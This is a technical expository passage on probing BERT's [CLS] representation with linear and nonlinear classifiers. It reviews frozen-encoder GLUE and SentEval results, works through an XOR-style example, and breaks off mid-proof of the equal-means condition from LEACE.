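# Linear and nonlinear probing of BERT's [CLS] representation

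## BERT, the [CLS] vector and probing classifiers

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a neural network that turns text into vectors, which are lists of numbers that other programs can use to classify, search or compare texts. Google released it in October 2018, and language researchers still build on it in 2026. BERT places a special token, [CLS] (for "classification"), before every input, and the vector it computes at that token often serves as a summary of the whole sentence.

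Researchers often study what information the [CLS] vector contains by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of the sentence from the vector alone, such as whether a film review is positive or whether the main verb is in the past tense. The result depends on both the vector and the kind of probe. A linear probe, which can only weight the vector's numbers and add them up, may fail on a property that a small neural network predicts well from the same vector. How to interpret such a failure depends partly on how BERT computes the vector and what Google trained BERT to do.

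### From text to vector

BERT first splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word pieces, so "flightless" becomes "flight" and "less". Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe two sizes of the model in *BERT*. The base model has 12 layers, 768 numbers per token and 110 million parameters, while the large model has 24 layers, 1,024 numbers per token and 340 million parameters. The figures below are for the base model.

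Each token starts out as the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its segment (the first or second of two texts) and one for its position. The model code that Google (2018) published then normalises the sum. For [CLS] all three parts are constant, since it is always the same token, in the first segment, at position 0. Its starting vector

$$h^{(0)} = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(e_{\mathrm{CLS}} + s_{A} + p_{0})$$

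is therefore the same 768 numbers for every sentence. A probe on this layer-0 vector can do no better than guess the most common label. Whatever the [CLS] position holds about a particular sentence in higher layers must have come from the other tokens, and attention is the only route.

Attention works as follows. Each layer has 12 attention heads, and each head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value of 64 numbers each. The head's output at [CLS] is a weighted average of all the values:

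$$\sum_j \alpha_j v_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_{\mathrm{CLS}} \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{64}}\right)$$

The softmax produces positive weights that sum to one, and tokens whose keys best match the [CLS] query contribute most. The layer joins the outputs of the 12 attention heads, multiplies them by another matrix and adds the result to the old [CLS] vector. A small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately.

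In the first layer, the [CLS] query is the same for every sentence because it is computed from the same input vector. Only the other tokens' keys and values differ between sentences. From the second layer on, the query also varies with the sentence. By then the other tokens' vectors contain some context, so [CLS] can attend to a "good" whose vector a nearby "not" has already changed. [CLS] can attend to later tokens because BERT's attention runs in both directions. In a left-to-right model such as GPT, a token in first position could attend only to itself.

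The [CLS] vector does not necessarily collect all the information about a sentence. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of more than 150 studies, concluded that the functions of the special tokens were not yet well understood. It also noted that the vectors of all the other tokens carry at least some information about the sentence.

### What Google trained the vector for

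BERT learned from two tasks at once. In masked-word prediction, the training program picks 15% of the tokens at random, and BERT predicts them from their context. For a picked token such as "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", the program substitutes [MASK] 80% of the time and a random word 10% of the time ("my dog is apple"), and leaves the word unchanged the remaining 10% of the time. BERT predicts the original token from the final-layer vector at that position.

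In next-sentence prediction, BERT receives two passages and predicts whether the second followed the first in the source text. For example, "the man went to the store" is followed by "he bought a gallon of milk" and not by "penguins are flightless birds". BERT makes this prediction from the [CLS] position, and Devlin and colleagues report that the final model reaches 97–98% accuracy.

BERT never has to predict a masked word at position 0, where [CLS] sits. Google's *create_pretraining_data.py* (2018), the script that prepares the training examples, skips [CLS] and the separator tokens when it gathers candidates for masking. No other token attends to the final [CLS] state either, since no further layer follows, so next-sentence prediction is the only objective that trains that state directly. Masked-word prediction still shapes it indirectly, because other tokens can attend to [CLS] in the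 lower layers and all positions in a layer share the same weights.

Next-sentence prediction may not require the vector to encode much. The script takes the false second passage from a different document (barring a rare failure after ten tries), so a difference in topic will often be enough to identify it, and a vector could support that judgement without recording the tense of a verb or the order of two words. Devlin and colleagues warned in a footnote that the vector is "not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning" (further training that changes BERT's own weights for a task). They attributed this to the training objective but gave no measurement. Their one experiment with a frozen encoder, whose weights stay fixed, was on recognising names in text and used the vectors of individual words. The frozen features scored 96.1 F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall),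 against 96.4 for fine-tuning. This shows that frozen BERT holds useful information, but not how much of it is in the [CLS] vector.

### The [CLS] vector and the pooler output

Two different vectors go by the name "[CLS]" in the literature. One is the final-layer hidden state at the first token, here called the [CLS] vector and written $h$. The other is the pooler output, which Google's code computes from it with one more layer:

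$$z = \tanh(W_p h + b_p)$$

where $W_p$ is a 768-by-768 matrix. A linear layer with two outputs then turns $z$ into the next-sentence judgement; *How downstream tasks work*, a thread on the forum of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, includes a printout of both layers. Hugging Face's *BERT* documentation lists the hidden states and the pooler output as separate items, and notes that next-sentence prediction trained the pooler's weights.

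The confusion between the [CLS] vector and the pooler output goes back to BERT's release. Devlin and colleagues define the input to their task classifiers as the final hidden vector, but the usage example in Google's code feeds the classifier the pooler output. The documentation for *bert_pooler* in the AllenNLP research library describes the pooler output as an embedding for the [CLS] token. In *The Universe of Utterances According to BERT*, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) write of CLS embeddings but state in their methods that they analysed the pooler output. Over 6,507 English sentences, a single direction accounted for more than half of the pooler output's variance and three directions for 76%. Finding out whether the [CLS] vector is this redundant would take a separate measurement, because the pooler's tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1.

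The distinction between $h$ and $z$ matters a good deal for linear probes. Since $z$ is a function of $h$, it cannot contain more information about any label than $h$ does, but it can hold that information in a form that suits a linear probe better, or lose it altogether. A linear probe on $z$ amounts to a small neural network on $h$ whose hidden layer Google has already trained and fixed.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

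A probe is a classifier trained on a frozen encoder's vectors to predict a label. The researcher runs each labelled sentence through BERT once, stores the vector, fits the probe on some of the sentences and scores it on the rest. A linear probe computes

$$p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h + b)$$

With two classes, $W$ has 2 × 768 entries and $b$ has 2, which makes 1,538 parameters. The predicted class changes where the two scores are equal, and those points form a flat hyperplane in the 768-dimensional space. (Only the difference between the two scores matters, so 769 numbers would be enough. In that form the probe is ordinary logistic regression.)

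An MLP probe, short for multilayer perceptron, puts one or more hidden layers in between. With one hidden layer it computes

$$p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2)$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without $\sigma$ the two matrices would multiply into one and the probe would be linear again; with it, the boundary between the classes can bend. For $m$ hidden units and two classes the count is $771m + 2$: 38,552 parameters for 50 units, and 592,130 for 768.

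The pooler and the next-sentence layer together also have 592,130 parameters and the same form as an MLP probe with 768 tanh units. So even during pretraining, the only classifier attached to the final [CLS] vector was nonlinear. Pretraining optimized the pooler output to make the next-sentence label linearly separable, but it did not directly optimize the [CLS] vector to make any label linearly separable.

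When Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for classification, they put a single linear layer on top of [CLS] for each task and trained all of BERT's weights along with it. Good results from this setup show that training can change the encoder so that a linear layer suffices, but they aren't evidence that a linear layer would have sufficed before fine-tuning.

### What linear probes were meant to measure

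In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced these probes as a tool for image-recognition networks. They fitted a separate linear classifier to the features at each layer, without letting it affect the network, and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points.

They began from an apparent paradox. If $Z$ is computed from $Y$ alone, and $Y$ from $X$, then the data processing inequality holds:

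$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much information one variable carries about another. Each layer of a network can therefore only keep or lose information about the image. But probes on deeper layers did better. In ResNet-50, a network for classifying photographs, the probe's error fell from 99% on the input to 31% at the last block. In a small network for handwritten digits, the probe's test error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers even while their weights were still random, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. Random layers cannot have added information about the digits, so they must have rearranged it into a form that a linear classifier could separate.

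Alain and Bengio meant their probes to measure linear separability, which they explicitly distinguished from information content. They compared a picture of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of the same picture. The dump contains at least as much information, but only the picture would let a person recognize the danger in time to run.

They chose linear classifiers for two reasons. Fitting one is a convex problem, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. The networks they studied also ended in a linear classifier for the same labels, so a probe showed how close each layer's features were to ones the final classifier could use. The first reason applies to BERT too, but the second mostly doesn't, because the labels in a probing study usually have nothing to do with BERT's training and because a nonlinear pooler follows the [CLS] vector. A low linear score on [CLS] therefore doesn't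 show that the layer works badly for what BERT was trained to do.

### The tasks

Most of the labels in this literature come from two collections originally built to compare models. Li (2022) points out in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* that probing instead aims to deepen understanding of models already in wide use, and that a high score matters less.

*SentEval* (Conneau and Kiela, 2018) is a toolkit for testing sentence vectors. For classification tasks, it computes the vectors and trains a logistic regression on them, which is a linear probe. *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data* (Conneau, Kiela and colleagues, 2017) had used the same procedure. One SentEval task has about 11,000 film-review snippets, including this negative one: "Too slow for a younger crowd, too shallow for an older one."

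Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) worried in *What you can cram into a single vector* that tasks like this are too complex to reveal which information a vector contains, so they added ten simpler ones. For the sentence "the man went to the store", a surface label is the length, sorted into ranges. A syntactic label is whether the words are in their original order or two adjacent words have been swapped, as in "the man to went the store". A semantic label is the tense of the main verb, here past, although in English the verb's form alone often reveals it.

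GLUE, by Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, is a benchmark of broader language-understanding tasks, some of them with deliberately little training data. Devlin and colleagues used these eight:

| Task | Input | What to predict | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | one sentence | positive or negative film review | 67,000 |
| CoLA | one sentence | whether the sentence is acceptable English | 8,500 |
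| MNLI | two sentences | entailment, contradiction or neither | 392,000 |
| RTE | two sentences | entailment or not | 2,500 |
| QNLI | question and sentence | whether the sentence contains the answer | 108,000 |
| QQP | two questions | whether they mean the same | 363,000 |
| MRPC | two sentences | whether they mean the same | 3,500 |
| STS-B | two sentences | similarity, from 1 to 5 | 5,700 |

For the pair tasks, BERT takes both texts in one input, as it did in pretraining. Single-sentence tasks fit less naturally because Google's data script always builds an input from two passages, so BERT was never pretrained on a lone sentence, and next-sentence prediction doesn't apply to one.

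### Present, linearly accessible, used

If a linear probe predicts tense from the [CLS] vector only at chance level, the vector may contain no information about tense, or it may encode the tense of every sentence in an arrangement that no hyperplane can divide. Information about a label is present if the vector and the label have nonzero mutual information, which is defined without reference to any probe. The label is linearly accessible, a narrower property, if a linear probe can predict it on sentences outside its training set. Clear success on those sentences also shows that the information is present. If the linear probe fails but an MLP probe succeeds, that is evidence for a nonlinear arrangement, provided that the MLP hasn't simply memorised its training data. Researchers disagree about whether simple or expressive probes are better, and part of that dispute is about whether a probe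 should test for the presence of information or for its linear accessibility.

A probe score cannot establish whether BERT uses the information. Rogers and colleagues quote Tenney and co-workers, who say that observing a pattern with a probe "does not tell us how it is used". Finding out requires an intervention. In amnesic probing, which the survey describes, researchers remove a property from the model's vectors and check whether its predictions change. Elazar and colleagues used this method in 2020 and found that word prediction relies on part-of-speech information. The pretrained model can use the final [CLS] vector in very few ways, because only the pooler and the next-sentence layer come after it. BERT could use the tense of a sentence there only to judge whether one passage follows another.

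## How much linear probes recover from the frozen [CLS] vector

A simple classifier can recover much more from the frozen [CLS] vector on some tasks than on others. It classifies film reviews as positive or negative with about 85% accuracy, compared with 93% when BERT's weights are fine-tuned. On recognising paraphrases in news text, it is barely more accurate than answering "same meaning" every time. These measurements come from different layers, classifiers and datasets, so comparisons between them need care.

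### GLUE scores with the encoder frozen

The fullest set of raw scores comes from *What Would Elsa Do?* (Lee, Tang and Lin, 2019), which tested how many of BERT's layers need fine-tuning to do well on GLUE. The table compares fine-tuning the whole base model with freezing all 12 layers and training only the output layers on top. Both scores are averages over five runs on GLUE's development sets. The "constant answer" column is the best score possible without reading the text, calculated from the label counts in those sets. The last column is the frozen model's gain over the constant answer as a share of the fine-tuned model's gain.

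| Task | Measure | Constant answer | Frozen | Fine-tuned | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B (similarity) | correlation | 0 | 78.1 | 88.8 | 88% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | accuracy | 50.9 | 84.9 | 92.7 | 81% |
| QNLI (contains the answer?) | accuracy | 50.5 | 74.5 | 91.4 | 59% |
| QQP (same question?) | F1 | 53.8 | 72.0 | 87.9 | 53% |
| CoLA (acceptable English?) | Matthews correlation | 0 | 29.4 | 58.3 | 50% |
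| MNLI (entailment, three-way) | accuracy | 35.4 | 56.4 | 84.2 | 43% |
| RTE (entailment, two-way) | accuracy | 52.7 | 57.5 | 67.6 | 32% |
| MRPC (same meaning?) | F1 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 90.3 | 3% |

The baseline matters most for interpreting the MRPC score. Answering "same meaning" to every MRPC development pair gives an F1 of 81.2, because 68% of the pairs are paraphrases. BERT's frozen score of 81.5 is barely higher, even though it is close to the 84.9 on SST-2. Lee and colleagues also tested RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT trained without next-sentence prediction. With its layers frozen, it scored exactly 81.2 on MRPC and 0.0 on CoLA, as a constant answer would. RTE is only slightly better evidence of success. BERT beat the constant answer there by 4.8 points, or about 13 of the 277 development pairs.

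These are not strictly linear probes. The output layer that Lee and colleagues left trainable has 0.6 million parameters, which matches the size of BERT's pooler. If it is the pooler, their classifier is an MLP probe that starts from Google's pretrained weights, and it should score higher than a linear probe. The training procedure may have lowered the scores, because Lee and colleagues reused the learning rates that worked best for fine-tuning the full model and made only three passes over the data. Three passes amount to fewer than 500 updates on RTE but more than 70,000 on MNLI, so short training is a less convincing explanation for the 56.4% on MNLI.

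Linear probes do well on sentiment and badly on entailment, roughly as one would expect if the [CLS] vector records a sentence's topic and tone but few precise relations between two sentences. The high STS-B score fits this explanation less well. But BERT processes the two sentences together, so attention can compare their words and pass the result to [CLS], where the classifier only has to extract it. The same comparison is possible on MNLI, but overlap in words and topic is a weaker guide to the correct label there than on STS-B.

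Lee and colleagues also froze nine layers and trained the top three. MNLI accuracy rose to 82.0% and QNLI to 89.5%, both within about two points of full fine-tuning. The frozen layers had therefore computed most of the information needed for these tasks, but they may not have stored it at [CLS], since the three trained layers could still use information from every other token.

### Newer encoders

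Encoders' fine-tuned performance has improved a good deal since 2019, but their frozen vectors have not improved consistently. In *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders*, Dervishi, Videau and LeCun (2026) fitted linear probes to six encoders on the same eight GLUE tasks. They used ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, on up to 10,000 labelled examples per task. For each task they reported the best result over a range of penalties, which makes the scores slightly optimistic.

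This experiment differs from the 2019 one in two important ways. Its probes use the average of all token vectors in the last layer (mean pooling) instead of [CLS], and its "BERT" is a modern reimplementation with 28 layers and 239 million parameters, trained only on masked-word prediction.

| Encoder | MNLI | SST-2 | CoLA | STS-B | Frozen average, 8 tasks | Fine-tuned average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
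| BERT (retrained) | 58.6 | 84.9 | 27.4 | 79.5 | 67.4 | 86.4 |
| CrossBERT | 61.6 | 90.6 | 47.9 | 84.8 | 73.8 | 86.6 |
| ELECTRA (retrained) | 69.2 | 86.9 | 58.8 | 87.5 | 76.9 | 87.8 |
| ModernBERT | 63.7 | 86.7 | 40.7 | 83.0 | 71.2 | 90.5 |
| NeoBERT | 47.9 | 78.0 | 10.1 | 66.1 | 58.7 | 88.8 |
| DeBERTaV3 | 76.6 | 86.5 | 67.1 | 90.1 | 81.3 | 91.4 |

The retrained BERT's scores are close to those from 2019, with 84.9 on SST-2 in both cases and 58.6 against 56.4 on MNLI. Some of this similarity must be coincidence, because the encoder, probe and pooling all differed. Still, averaging over all tokens did little better on entailment, so using the [CLS] position is probably not the only reason that frozen scores on MNLI are low.

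Fine-tuned scores are a poor guide to frozen ones. NeoBERT took more than 40 times as much computation to train as the retrained BERT and scores 2.4 points higher after fine-tuning, but its frozen average is almost nine points lower. The two encoders with the best frozen averages, ELECTRA and DeBERTaV3, were both trained to detect words that another network had substituted. Dervishi and colleagues designed CrossBERT, which keeps masked-word prediction but uses a separate small network to reconstruct the missing words, so the encoder's own vectors don't have to serve that purpose.

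In a series of BERT-type models of increasing size, the two largest (over 500 million parameters) had lower frozen scores than the smallest, which was a tenth of their size. Taking the vectors from three layers below the top, rather than from the top layer, raised the 239-million-parameter model's average score from 67.4 to 70.2. Dervishi and colleagues conjecture that the last layers specialise in reconstructing masked words. This may well explain the result for averaged token vectors, but it applies less directly to the original BERT's final [CLS] vector, which is never used to predict a word.

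Training length also matters. In *Predict and Reconstruct*, Boukhari (2026) trained a small encoder on masked words for three passes over a Wikipedia corpus. A linear layer on its averaged vectors reached 68.7% on SST-2 and 51.4% on MNLI. The retrained BERT, which trained for much longer, scored 16 points higher on sentiment but only seven points higher on entailment, although Boukhari encoded the two sentences of each MNLI pair separately, which makes that task harder.

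### Layers and pooling on single sentences

Most GLUE tasks involve sentence pairs, and none isolates a single property such as tense. In *Universal Text Representation from BERT*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2019) used SentEval, which includes single-sentence tasks and tests of individual properties. For every classification task, they trained a linear probe (logistic regression) on the [CLS] vector from each layer.

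The upper layers generally did better than the lower ones, as one would expect if [CLS] gathers information layer by layer. But the middle layers did best for the tense of the main verb and the number (singular or plural) of the subject and object. A grammatical property that scores low on the final [CLS] vector may therefore score higher a few layers down.

Ma and colleagues then compared [CLS] with other ways of getting one vector per sentence, including mean pooling and the vector at [SEP], the token that marks the end of a passage. The last column of the table, from their comparison across models, gives the scores for averaged GloVe vectors. GloVe is an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context.

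| Kind of task | [CLS] | [SEP] | Mean pooling | GloVe average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification | 90.7 | 88.9 | 95.4 | 92.8 |
| Semantic properties | 90.3 | 86.7 | 93.7 | 84.6 |
| Syntactic properties | 78.2 | 72.2 | 86.0 | 71.0 |
| Entailment | 72.4 | 66.1 | 89.3 | 88.2 |
| Surface properties | 45.6 | 42.8 | 78.9 | 72.1 |
| Semantic similarity | 34.1 | 13.0 | 84.5 | 76.7 |

Ma and colleagues divided the raw score on each task by the best score that any model in their study achieved, so these numbers are not accuracies. If the best model reached 90% accuracy and a [CLS] probe reached 81%, the probe would score 90. Random guessing on a balanced two-way task with the same best model would score 56. Guessing would score far lower on the surface-property tasks, where the probe has to pick one of six length ranges or one of a thousand words. Part of the gap between 90.7 for text classification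 and 45.6 for surface properties therefore comes from this difference in chance scores.

The BERT columns are also averages over all layers. Averaging probably lowers scores more for [CLS] than for mean pooling, because little information from the other tokens has reached [CLS] in the lowest layers, while those tokens' own vectors encode their words from the start. The final [CLS] vector alone would presumably score higher than 90.7 on text classification.

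With that allowance, the comparison with GloVe is still instructive. The layer-averaged [CLS] vector beats a plain average of context-free word vectors on syntactic and semantic properties, and loses to it everywhere else. What it adds over a bag of words seems to be mainly grammatical. What it lacks is a record of the words themselves, which an average of word vectors retains almost by construction. (Replacing the logistic regression with an MLP made no significant difference in Ma and colleagues' sentence experiments, which used mean pooling in the comparison across models.)

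Mean pooling scores highest in every row, by under five points for text classification and by more than 50 for semantic similarity. The similarity row needs separate treatment because SentEval scores several of its similarity datasets by the cosine similarity of two sentence vectors, without training a probe.

Kim, Yoo and Lee (2021), in *Self-Guided Contrastive Learning for BERT Sentence Representations*, used cosine similarity to compare sentence vectors on seven similarity datasets. Final-layer [CLS] vectors had an average rank correlation of 31.4 with human ratings, against 52.6 for mean pooling and 61.3 for averaged GloVe vectors. On STS-B alone, [CLS] scored 20.3, whereas Lee and colleagues obtained 78.1 from a frozen [CLS] on the same dataset. The gap has two likely causes. Kim and colleagues encoded the sentences separately, so BERT could not compare them. Cosine similarity also gives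 every direction in the vector a fixed weight, while a trained classifier can ignore directions unrelated to meaning.

Devlin and colleagues' warning that the [CLS] vector is not meaningful without fine-tuning is therefore well supported for measuring similarity by distance, but too strong for recovering sentiment or tense with a linear probe.

### Grammar, one property at a time

The cosine similarity between two sentence vectors can also be a poor guide to what linear probes will find in them. In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) represented each sentence by its [CLS] vector, by the average of its token vectors and by the vector of one random token. They measured the angles between these vectors, then trained linear probes on each type for FlashHolmes, a benchmark of 216 linguistic tasks. They used multilingual BERT, so their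 scores may differ somewhat from those of the English model.

BERT's [CLS] and averaged vectors point in quite different directions, yet the probes score almost the same on both. The average morphology score (word forms and agreement) is 0.698 for [CLS] and 0.706 for the averaged vectors, and the average syntax scores are 0.705 and 0.752. ELECTRA's two vectors are nearly at right angles, and their morphology scores are also close, at 0.878 and 0.904. In a multilingual RoBERTa, the two vectors are very similar by cosine, but the [CLS] probe scores 0.339 on morphology and the averaged one 0.667. The benchmark scores classification by macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores of all classes), and a constant answer gets 0.333 on a balanced two-way task, so the RoBERTa [CLS] probe recovered practically nothing.

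The scores on single tasks say more than the averages do:

| Property | [CLS] | Averaged tokens | Random token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 0.883 | 0.885 | 0.844 |
| Two adjacent words swapped | 0.828 | 0.841 | 0.786 |
| Number of the subject | 0.774 | 0.808 | 0.707 |
| Number of the object | 0.737 | 0.791 | 0.660 |
| Two coordinated clauses swapped | 0.649 | 0.623 | 0.555 |
| Second passage follows the first | 0.615 | 0.429 | 0.429 |
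| Sentence-level sentiment | 0.237 | 0.425 | 0.133 |
| Which of 1,000 words occurs | 0.040 | 0.084 | 0.020 |

A linear probe can recover tense about as well from [CLS] as from the average of the token vectors, and nearly as well from a random token. BERT evidently encodes tense across the whole sentence, so a high score for tense is not evidence that [CLS] has a special role as a summary.

Next-sentence prediction is the only task in the table where [CLS] clearly stands out, and it is also the task the vector was trained on. The other two vectors score 0.429, exactly what a constant answer would score if one label were three times as common as the other. The [CLS] score of 0.615 is still modest, since BERT's own pooler and output layer can make this judgement from the [CLS] vector with 97–98% accuracy, though the data, the measure and the version of BERT all differ.

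Some of the benchmark's results need to be set aside. In many rows, including those for named entities and word senses, the three vectors score the same to within a thousandth, most likely because these tasks concern particular words and the choice of sentence vector had no effect. These rows shrink the differences between the vectors' averages for semantics, discourse and reasoning, making [CLS] look closer to mean pooling than it is. For sentence length, every vector from every encoder scored 0.048, which is the score for always giving the same answer when six classes are equally common. Ma and colleagues found plenty of surface information in averaged BERT vectors, so the problem is probably how the benchmark's probe was trained on that task.

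Nastase and Merlo also tested phrase structure. They trained a small nonlinear network to pick out the sentence with the same pattern of phrases as a given one. When they trained and tested it on BERT's [CLS] vectors, it reached an F1 of 0.896. When they trained it on averaged vectors and tested it on [CLS] vectors, it reached 1.000. The [CLS] vectors therefore contained the structure in much the same form as the averaged vectors, and the first score was lower because the network was harder to train on [CLS] vectors. The sentences followed only 14 patterns, so perfect scores were easier to reach than they would be on ordinary text.

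### Near-perfect scores and what they test

Two other studies report near-perfect scores for linear probes on [CLS]. Both use narrow sets of sentences, and how much the scores mean depends on how the researchers built those sets.

Marion, Biau and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Layers Provably Solve Single-Location Regression*, generated texts from templates, along the lines of "The city is nice. Her black cat is really mean." The label is the sentiment of the adjective in the second sentence, here negative. They then trained a logistic regression on the [CLS] vector at each layer of the frozen base model. At layer 0, where the vector is constant, its accuracy was 50%. Averaged over layers 1 to 12, the results were:

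| Texts | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 15,552 | 100% |
| Same templates and adjectives, other words changed | 4,608 | 95% |
| Unseen adjectives, a new template, or both | 3,072, 144 and 96 | 64–75% |

The adjective in the first sentence is a distractor, and a second template puts the relevant adjective before the noun instead of at the end of the second sentence. Counting positive and negative words can't classify a text that has one of each. The probe can classify every training text correctly only if the [CLS] vector linearly encodes which adjective belongs to the second sentence.

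Perfect separation is less remarkable than the number of texts suggests, because the texts are combinations of a small stock of words. If each word in a given slot shifts the [CLS] vector by a roughly constant amount, a hyperplane that separates a handful of adjectives will separate all the thousands of texts containing them. Marion and colleagues stress that a separating hyperplane is far from guaranteed because the training set is much larger than the vector's 768 dimensions, which would be right if the points and labels were arbitrary.

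The drop on unseen adjectives is therefore the more informative result. If the probe had found a general direction for sentiment, it should have lost little accuracy on new adjectives. Its accuracy of 64–75% is above chance, so some of what it learned generalizes, but much of the 95% must depend on having seen the same adjectives in training. The experiment also leaves out most of what makes real reviews difficult, such as negation, irony and mixed judgements, so the 84.9% on SST-2 is a better measure of performance on those.

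Liu and Wu (2026), in *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, used natural sentences from fiction. Argument-structure constructions are clause patterns that carry a meaning of their own, and the probe had to tell four of them apart:

- resultative: "She painted the wall red"
- caused-motion: "He pushed the cart into the garage"
- ditransitive: "She gave him a book"
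- *way* construction: "He fought his way to the top"

There were four kinds of sentence, with 200 of each, so chance is 25%. A linear classifier on [CLS] scored near chance at layer 1, then above 90% from layer 2 through layer 12, and often above 95%. Liu and Wu tested it on sentences held out from training, so it can't have succeeded by memorising them.

The probe could have succeeded by spotting particular words, however. Liu and Wu found their examples by searching for word patterns, and every *way* sentence contains the word "way". A classifier that recognised this word and guessed among the other three constructions would already score 50%. Sentences from the other searches also contain cues, such as an adjective after the object for resultatives, a preposition for many caused-motion sentences, and often a pronoun straight after the verb for ditransitives. Liu and Wu don't report how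 well a classifier does using only the list of words in each sentence, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining accuracy depends on anything more abstract. Their result does show that by layer 2 the [CLS] vector contains enough cues, of whatever kind, for a hyperplane to separate the four groups.

The jump in probe scores between layers 1 and 2 is suspicious. Liu and Wu report the same jump for probes on the verb and on the object. But the object of a *way* sentence is the word "way", so a probe on its vector should detect the construction even at layer 1. A chance-level score there suggests a problem with the layer-1 measurement, so the claim that the information first appears at layer 2 needs checking.

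### Results by kind of task

The table lists the most direct measurement for each kind of task. The scores are on different scales, so they are best compared within a row.

| Kind of task | Frozen [CLS] | For comparison | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review (SST-2) | 84.9% | constant answer 50.9%, fine-tuned 92.7% | Lee and colleagues also trained a hidden layer |
| Tense of the main verb | 0.883 | averaged tokens 0.885, random token 0.844 | multilingual BERT |
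| Number of subject and object | 0.774 and 0.737 | averaged tokens 0.808 and 0.791 | multilingual BERT; middle layers may do better |
| Clause construction | over 90% from layer 2 | chance 25% | individual words give away some of the answers |
| Acceptability (CoLA) | 29.4 | constant answer 0, fine-tuned 58.3 | trained hidden layer |
| Length and word content | 45.6 | mean pooling 78.9 | relative to the best model and averaged over layers |
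| Entailment, sentences read together (MNLI) | 56.4% | constant answer 35.4%, fine-tuned 84.2% | trained hidden layer |
| Paraphrase, sentences read together (MRPC) | 81.5 F1 | constant answer 81.2, fine-tuned 90.3 | trained hidden layer, few updates |
| Similarity, sentences read together (STS-B) | 78.1 | constant answer 0, fine-tuned 88.8 | trained hidden layer |
| Similarity, sentences read separately (STS-B) | 20.3 | mean pooling 47.3 | cosine only, no trained probe |

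## How a label can be present while a linear probe fails

A linear probe can score at chance even when the vectors completely determine the label. Four points in a plane are enough to show this, and the same reasoning gives a general condition under which a linear probe learns nothing.

### Four points

Suppose a vector has only two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either 1 or −1, and the label is positive when they have the same sign:

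| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1x_2$ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | positive |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | positive |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | negative |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | negative |

A linear probe would fail on subject–verb agreement if the vector had only two features, one for whether the subject is plural and one for whether the verb is. "The dogs bark" and "the dog barks" are grammatical, while "the dogs barks" and "the dog bark" are not. Neither feature alone helps in judging the sentence, but the two together determine whether it is grammatical.

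The two positive points and the two negative points both have their mean at (0, 0). A logistic regression gives each point a score $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ and predicts "positive" with probability $1/(1+e^{-f})$. No weights can classify all four points correctly, because the scores in each class add up to $2b$, so $b$ would have to be above zero for the positive points and below zero for the negative points.

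Logistic regression doesn't try to get as many points right as possible, though. It minimises the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. This loss is a convex function of the score, meaning that the average loss at two scores is at least the loss at their average. Within each class the average score is $b$, so the average loss over the four points satisfies

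$$\text{loss} \;\ge\; \tfrac12\log(1+e^{-b}) + \tfrac12\log(1+e^{b}) \;\ge\; \log 2 \approx 0.693$$

Both inequalities become equalities only when $w_1 = w_2 = b = 0$. The best logistic regression therefore predicts 50% for every point, as it would without the vector as input.

One extra feature, the product $x_1x_2$, is enough to recover the label. The score $f = c\,x_1x_2$ classifies all four points correctly for any positive $c$, and the loss falls towards zero as $c$ grows. An MLP probe doesn't need anyone to supply the product, because two ReLU units can build a feature that does the same job:

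$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2) = |x_1+x_2|$$

This is 2 for the positive points and 0 for the negative ones.

The line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ still classifies three of the four points correctly, since it separates (1, 1) from the other three. Logistic regression does not produce this line because the misclassified point lies three times as far from it as the others do. With the score $f = x_1 + x_2 - 1$, the average loss is 0.997, well above that of the constant prediction. Dividing the score by ten keeps the accuracy at 75% and lowers the loss to 0.697, which is still slightly above that of the constant prediction. Whether a linear classifier "fails" on these points therefore depends on the loss as well as on the class of functions.

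### The equal-means condition

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved a general version of this result for any number of classes and dimensions. It covers every loss that is convex in the score, which includes log loss and squared error but not the error rate. No linear predictor beats the best constant prediction under any such loss exactly when all classes have the same mean vector:

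$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid y = k] = \mathbb{E}[h] \quad \text{for every class } k$$

One direction of the proof uses the same argument as the one about the four points. For a linear predictor and a convex loss, replacing each vector with the mean of its class cannot raise the average loss. If all the class means are equal, every vector becomes the same point, so the predictor gives the same output for all of them. The original loss was therefore at least as high as the loss of that constant prediction.

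For the other direction, start from the best constant prediction under log loss, which gives each class $k$ a probability equal to its frequency $p_k$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the probe's weights for class $k$ is then

$$p_k\left(\mathbb{E}[h] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid y=k]\right)$$

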